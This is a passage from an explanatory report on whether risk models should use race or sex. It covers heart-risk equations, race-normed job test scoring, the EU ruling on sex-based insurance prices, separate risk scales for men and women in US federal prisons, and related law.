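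The 2013 equations overestimated risk the most for Black adults in the test by Yadlowsky and colleagues, so a larger fall in their estimated risk is not necessarily an error. But if PREVENT now underestimates their risk, as the California data suggest, part of the fall is an overcorrection. Adding the social deprivation index does not fully solve this. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that the relative fall in estimated risk was still largest for Black patients even with the index included.

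The thresholds have since changed. The societies' March 2026 guideline on cholesterol and other blood fats replaces the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT, as Khan and Eaton summarize in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. It recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs from a ten-year risk of 5% and lists them as reasonable from 3% after a discussion between doctor and patient. The 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure also uses PREVENT.

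The estimates of Diao and colleagues therefore describe a policy that the societies did not adopt. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a pocket version of the new guideline, PREVENT's estimates are 40% to 50% lower than the old ones for the same patient. An old risk of 5% becomes 2.5% to 3%, and about as many adults qualify for a statin discussion at the new 3% threshold as did at the old 5%. An old risk of 7.5% becomes 3.75% to 4.5%, so people who were just above the old threshold for a recommendation now typically get a discussion instead.

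### The argument over race

One argument for including race is that a model without it can overestimate risk for one group and underestimate it for another, as in the diabetes example with White and Asian patients. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* makes this argument using data on a high-risk group in which 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had an event within three years. The researchers say that removing race from their model would lower a typical Black patient's estimated risk by about three percentage points, although their reported coefficient implies a little over two. Either way, other factors in the model account for most of the 15-point gap.

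Some other countries include ethnicity in their equations. Britain's QRISK3 and New Zealand's PREDICT both use ethnicity and local deprivation. The experts choosing a new equation for Australia counted measures of both as an advantage, according to *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia*. PREDICT was the model that met most of their criteria.

The objections to using race in the equations are both moral and practical. Northwestern University's *New AHA equations predict heart disease risk younger and without using race* (2023) presents the removal of race as a response to the need for health equity. Critics worry that doctors will take a race coefficient as evidence of a genetic difference when it may reflect poverty, stress or worse care. *Assessing cardiovascular disease risk and social determinants of health*, a study of people in the Eastern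 Caribbean, argues that race is a complex social category and that a choice between "African American" and "other" is far too crude to capture it.

Replacing race with social measures is difficult. Xia, An and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health*, found that low income, low education and unemployment were all associated with higher risk, but that adding only neighborhood measures of these factors to the 2013 equations did not improve the ranking of patients. Neighborhood measures also describe areas, such as zip codes, whose residents can differ widely.

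Another reason the new guideline gives for leaving race out is that it added no predictive value. A direct comparison partly supports this. HealthDay's *Risk Prediction Equations for Atherosclerotic CVD Perform Similarly by Race* reports that researchers fitted equations with the 2013 variables, once separately by race and once for both races together. The two versions had the same C-statistics for Black women, Black men and white men, and differed by 0.01 for white women.

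However, a C-statistic within one group measures only ranking, so it cannot detect estimates that are too low or too high for the whole group, an error that using race might correct. The study's calibration tests, which are more relevant, found no significant miscalibration in any of the four groups with either design. Separate equations by race therefore seem to have been unnecessary for these patients. The California results suggest that this is not true everywhere, and a hospital could check by comparing predicted and observed events for each group among its own patients.

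For patients with a risk of 3% to 5%, the guideline recommends considering "risk enhancers" that the equations leave out, and epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) lists "higher-risk ancestry" among them. Doctors can therefore still treat two patients with the same PREVENT score differently because of their ancestry, but they have no coefficient for how much it should count.

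## Job tests, insurance prices and prison release: what the law allowed

The heart societies chose to drop race from their equations. In hiring, insurance and criminal justice, that choice can be restricted by law. US law bans group-adjusted scores on job tests, and EU law bans separate insurance prices for men and women, but US federal prisons use separate risk models for men and women.

### Ranking job applicants within racial groups

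State employment offices in the United States used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. From 1981, a new scoring system compared each applicant only with people of the same racial or ethnic group. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 report by an expert committee, explains how it worked:

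1. The office combined the results for thinking, perception and coordination into five scores, one for each family of jobs.
2. It converted each score to a percentile within one of three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else.
3. It referred applicants to employers in order of their percentiles.

In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a percentile score of 70. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group. Applicants could also be misled. Reason's *Civil Rights*, a hostile magazine article, describes a handout that told them a score of 50 meant they had beaten 49% of test takers nationwide.

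The committee began its case for adjusting scores with the test's limited accuracy. The test's correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance was only about 0.3, while Black applicants scored on average about 0.9 standard deviations below white applicants. If an office referred the top 20% of majority applicants and used the same raw cutoff for everyone, it would refer only 4% of minority applicants. If it instead ranked applicants by percentile within their own group, it would refer 20% of minority applicants.

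A study of 136 carpenters shows who is harmed by the test's mistakes. The carpenters all had the job already, and the researchers chose cutoffs for passing the test and for counting as a good worker.

| | Passed, good worker | Passed, poor worker | Failed, good worker | Failed, poor worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Black | 8 | 5 | 8 | 24 |

The test failed half of the good Black carpenters but only 15% of the good white ones. Among carpenters who were bad at the job, it passed 45% of the white ones and 17% of the Black ones. On these figures, the test was unfair to Black workers.

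But among carpenters who passed, 38% of the Black workers and 13% of the white workers performed poorly, so the test overestimated the Black workers' performance. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Only 13 Black carpenters passed, and the supervisors' ratings may have been biased, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

The committee gave more weight to the good workers whom the test rejected. It argued that a test's errors should not fall most heavily on groups that already face discrimination.

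It also calculated how much of a test's benefit employers would lose through the adjustment. The gain in job performance from using a test is proportional to the test's correlation with performance. If the test predicted equally well for both groups, within-group scoring lowered this correlation from 0.22 to 0.20, so employers would lose about 10% of the gain. If the test overestimated Black workers' performance, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.18, a loss of about 20%. The loss hardly matters with three candidates for each job, but matters much more with 20.

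### An adjustment that shrinks as the test improves

Within-group scoring removes the whole difference in average scores, however accurate the test is. The committee also considered a smaller adjustment that gives equally good workers from both groups the same average score. If $m$ is the difference in average test scores and $r$ is the test's correlation with performance, it adds

$$(1-r^2)\,m$$

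to each minority applicant's score. To see why, measure scores and performance in standard deviations, and suppose one prediction formula fits both groups. A test gap of $m$ then implies a performance gap of $rm$. Within either group, workers who perform one unit better score $r$ units higher on average, so the performance gap explains $r^2m$ of the test gap. The remaining $(1-r^2)m$ is the difference between equally good workers.

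With a correlation of 0.3, this adjustment is 91% of the full gap, so the two methods gave nearly identical results for the GATB. With a correlation of 0.9, the adjustment would be 19% of the gap, and a perfect test would need no adjustment.

Critics, including a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, called within-group scoring intentional racial discrimination. The committee also worried that employers might assume equal percentiles meant equal raw scores or equal expected performance, and that applicants could claim minority status to get a higher score. The committee still recommended keeping some form of adjustment, partly because the race-neutral alternative, choosing at random among everyone above a minimum score, was much worse at predicting performance.

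### The 1991 ban and what it means for separate models

Congress rejected that advice. According to the Wisconsin Attorney General (1992), Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, titled "Prohibition against discriminatory use of test scores", bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, using different cutoff scores or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, sex or national origin.

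The ban does not cover every decision that takes race into account. Wisconsin's civil service used "expanded certification", which adds candidates from underrepresented groups to the list a hiring manager considers. The Wisconsin Attorney General found that Congress had aimed the ban at race-based scoring and apparently had not meant to prohibit this practice.

Within-group scoring and separate models can push predictions in opposite directions. The carpenters' data give the following estimates of the chance that someone is a good worker:

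| Test result | Shared model | Model for white carpenters | Model for Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 83% | 87% | 62% |
| Failed | 35% | 50% | 25% |

Separate models would lower the estimates for Black carpenters, because the shared model overestimates them, while within-group scoring would raise their scores. Within-group scoring gives every group the same distribution of scores, regardless of how well people do the job. A separate model is fitted to the outcomes in its group's data, even if that leaves the groups' scores far apart. Both methods can give two people with identical answers different results because of their race.

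It would be risky for an employer to argue that a separate model doesn't "adjust" a score because no earlier score exists. An applicant who fails under their own group's model but would pass under another's is in much the same position as someone facing a higher cutoff. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also prohibits employers from treating applicants differently because of race or sex, whether or not they use a test.

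Another way to reduce group differences is to change the questions. In a settlement with the Golden Rule Insurance Company, Illinois agreed to build its licensing tests for insurance agents, where possible, from questions on which Black and white candidates did similarly well, with everyone's answers counting equally. After three years, however, the National Academies reported only a modest reduction in the gap. The settlement's preference for easier questions worked against its aim, because gaps were smallest on very easy and very hard questions.

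### One insurance price for men and women

Insurers had long charged men and women different prices because the sexes differ in life expectancy and car accidents. A 2004 EU directive set a general rule against this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that, for contracts made after December 21, 2007, using sex to calculate risk must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals.

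But the directive let member states permit different prices if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*. Belgium used this exception for life insurance, and the consumer organization Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it.

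The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2011) struck down the exception because it had no time limit. EU lawmakers had chosen equal treatment as the rule, and the exception would let a state avoid that rule forever. This conflicted with Articles 21 and 23 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibit sex discrimination and require equality between women and men. The court did not find that the insurers' statistics were wrong. Separate prices had to end by December 21, 2012 (European Women's Lobby, 2011).

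Accuracy was already a condition of the exception, so a defense of separate models based only on accuracy would have failed.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 young men with average claims of €1,200 a year and 100 young women with average claims of €800. If the insurer charged only enough to cover claims, separate prices would be €1,200 for men and €800 for women. A single price would be €1,000, so women would pay €200 more and men €200 less. If a quarter of the women then gave up their insurance, the price would have to rise to about €1,029.

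The actual change is often smaller because insurers can still use other risk factors, such as engine size. If men tend to drive more powerful cars, they will still pay more on average. The judgment ended the direct use of sex in pricing but didn't require men and women to pay the same on average.

### Separate prison risk scores for men and women

The First Step Act of 2018 required US federal prisons to assess each prisoner's risk of reoffending. The prisons use PATTERN, a point system with separate scales for men and women. Each sex has one scale for any rearrest or return to federal custody and another for arrests for violence. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says the scales are separate because risk factors differ between the sexes.

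The scores affect how long people stay in prison. Eligible prisoners can earn ten days of credit toward early release or transfer for every 30 days, and those who remain at minimum or low risk earn five more. People at medium or high risk also have to petition the warden before the prison applies their credits.

The published scoring guide shows how much a person's sex can matter. One example is a 28-year-old who finished high school, has five criminal history points and an untreated drug problem, and has no record of violence, escapes, prison misconduct or completed programs.

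| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Age 26 to 29 | 28 | 24 |
| Four to six criminal history points | 16 | 16 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −6 |
| General score | 42 | 34 |
| Risk level | Medium | Low |

Both are at low risk on the violence scales. The woman can therefore earn the extra five days, but a man with the same record cannot.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested the current version of PATTERN on 35,136 men and 5,157 women released in the year to September 2019. Prisons did not yet use PATTERN then, so the researchers calculated the scores from old records. The AUC over three years was 77.5% for men and 77.6% for women on the general scales, and 77.0% for men and 74.5% for women on the violence scales.

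The next table shows the share of people at each risk level who had the event within three years.

| Risk level | Men, any return or rearrest | Women, any return or rearrest | Men, violent rearrest | Women, violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

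On the general scales, "low" and "medium" mean about the same for both sexes. On the violence scales, "high" means a much lower risk for women than for men, although only 56 women were in that category.

PATTERN's error rates differed between women and men even though its risk categories had similar meanings for both. If "medium" and "high" count as predictions of a return or rearrest, PATTERN missed 64% of the women who returned or were rearrested and 30% of the men. It wrongly flagged 11% of the other women and 29% of the other men. Much of this difference reflects the base rates, which were 31% for women and 47% for men.

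### What a split by sex leaves unresolved

PATTERN doesn't use race, and within each sex the same score means different risks for different racial groups. The researchers compared each group with white people of the same sex and score. A negative number below means the group had fewer events than white people with the same scores, so the scale overestimated the group's risk relative to that of white people.

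| Group | Men, any return or rearrest | Women, any return or rearrest | Men, violent rearrest | Women, violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 points | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

(An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

The general scales overestimate risk for Black people of both sexes, while the violence scales underestimate it, so a single adjustment for race could not correct both. Among Native American men rated minimum or low risk on the general scale, more than half returned to prison or were rearrested within three years.

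PATTERN's general scale wrongly flagged 41% of the Black men who stayed out of trouble, compared with 19% of the white men who did. A given score on the scale also does not mean the same risk for both races, so the scale can't be defended the way the developer of COMPAS defended its tool.

These figures measure arrests and returns to custody, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behavior, the scale may overestimate their reoffending by more than the table suggests. The National Institute of Justice is exploring using reconvictions instead, though these could also reflect bias.

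Building a separate scale for each combination of two sexes, five racial groups and two outcomes would require 20 scales. Some groups are far too small for this. The test included 96 Asian women, only one of whom had a violent rearrest.

Full separation is probably also unnecessary. In most comparisons, the researchers found no significant sign that the gap between races changed with the score, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each race would correct much of the problem on each scale. The main obstacle to this correction is legal. For Black men on the general scale, it would be roughly six or seven points, judging by how quickly the odds of a return or rearrest rise with the score.

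### Using race to decide what other facts mean

The US Constitution limits how governments use race more strictly than how they use sex. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to racial classifications, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for them. A classification by sex needs only a substantial connection to an important goal. This makes PATTERN's split by sex easier to defend than a split by race.

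Deborah Hellman (2020), a law professor, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that some uses of race in algorithms may avoid strict scrutiny. She distinguishes between using different thresholds for each race and using different "tracks". With different thresholds, a court might label white defendants high risk at a score of six or above, but Black defendants only at eight or above. Hellman agrees that this would trigger strict scrutiny and probably fail it. With different tracks, the algorithm uses race to decide which other facts are relevant. If unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones, the algorithm would count it only for white defendants.

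Her argument relies on two kinds of case in which the government used racial categories but courts did not apply strict scrutiny. In one, about the census, a district court held in 2000 that collecting information about people's race is not the same as using it to treat them differently. In the other, police searched for Black men after a victim described her attacker as Black. An appeals court did not treat this as a racial classification, because the police were following a description.

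Hellman draws two principles from these cases. A racial category is less suspect if its effects on people are indirect, and if using it does not rely on a generalization about a race. On her view, tracks may be less suspect because they apply the same standard to everyone, using whatever information is relevant for each person's group. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, another law article, similarly argues that the law restricts particular uses of race, not all awareness of it.

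In *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, Purves and Davis (2023) ask whether tracks differ morally from thresholds. There are good reasons to doubt that they do. A track can directly change a defendant's score, while a census answer affects nobody's sentence. The claim that housing is less predictive for Black defendants is also a generalization about a racial group, whereas a victim's description is evidence about one particular suspect.

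Tracks can also harm members of the group they are meant to help. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black and white defendants, and half of each group has stable housing. The table shows their estimated risks of reoffending:

| Housing | Shared model | White track | Black track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Unstable | 45% | 50% | 40% |

Who benefits from tracks depends on the threshold. At 42%, tracks help Black defendants with unstable housing, because they are no longer classified as high risk. At 38%, tracks classify every Black defendant as high risk, including those with stable housing, whom the shared model would classify as low risk. Tracks are more accurate than the shared model at both thresholds.

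Hellman's distinction would not help much with PATTERN's general scale. The scale's main problem is a roughly constant gap between races, and correcting it by subtracting six points from every Black man's score is mathematically the same as raising his threshold by six points. Hellman expects courts to reject thresholds that differ by race. Her argument predates the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which probably makes any official use of race harder to defend.

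### Current rules for credit, hiring and bias correction

The 1991 ban on group-adjusted test scores remains part of US employment law. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give less priority to cases about neutral practices with unequal effects. The order reduces the pressure on employers to fix a group-blind model that rejects more Black applicants, but it doesn't allow them to use a separate model for each race.

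In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from using race or sex to decide who gets a loan. But its regulations allow a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as age does not count against applicants who are 62 or over. The official commentary describes lenders that use one scorecard for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. Lenders can therefore use separate models for some age groups, but not for men and women.

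A developer may need sensitive data, such as people's race or health, to check whether a model works equally well for every group. In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

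These conditions suit methods that need data on race only during training, such as the balanced batches in the heart-scan study. Separate models for each race need that data for as long as the system is in use, so a permission that ends when the bias is corrected is a weak legal basis for them. Sex and age are not on the EU's list of specially protected data, so this restriction does not apply to separate models for men and women, though discrimination law still does.
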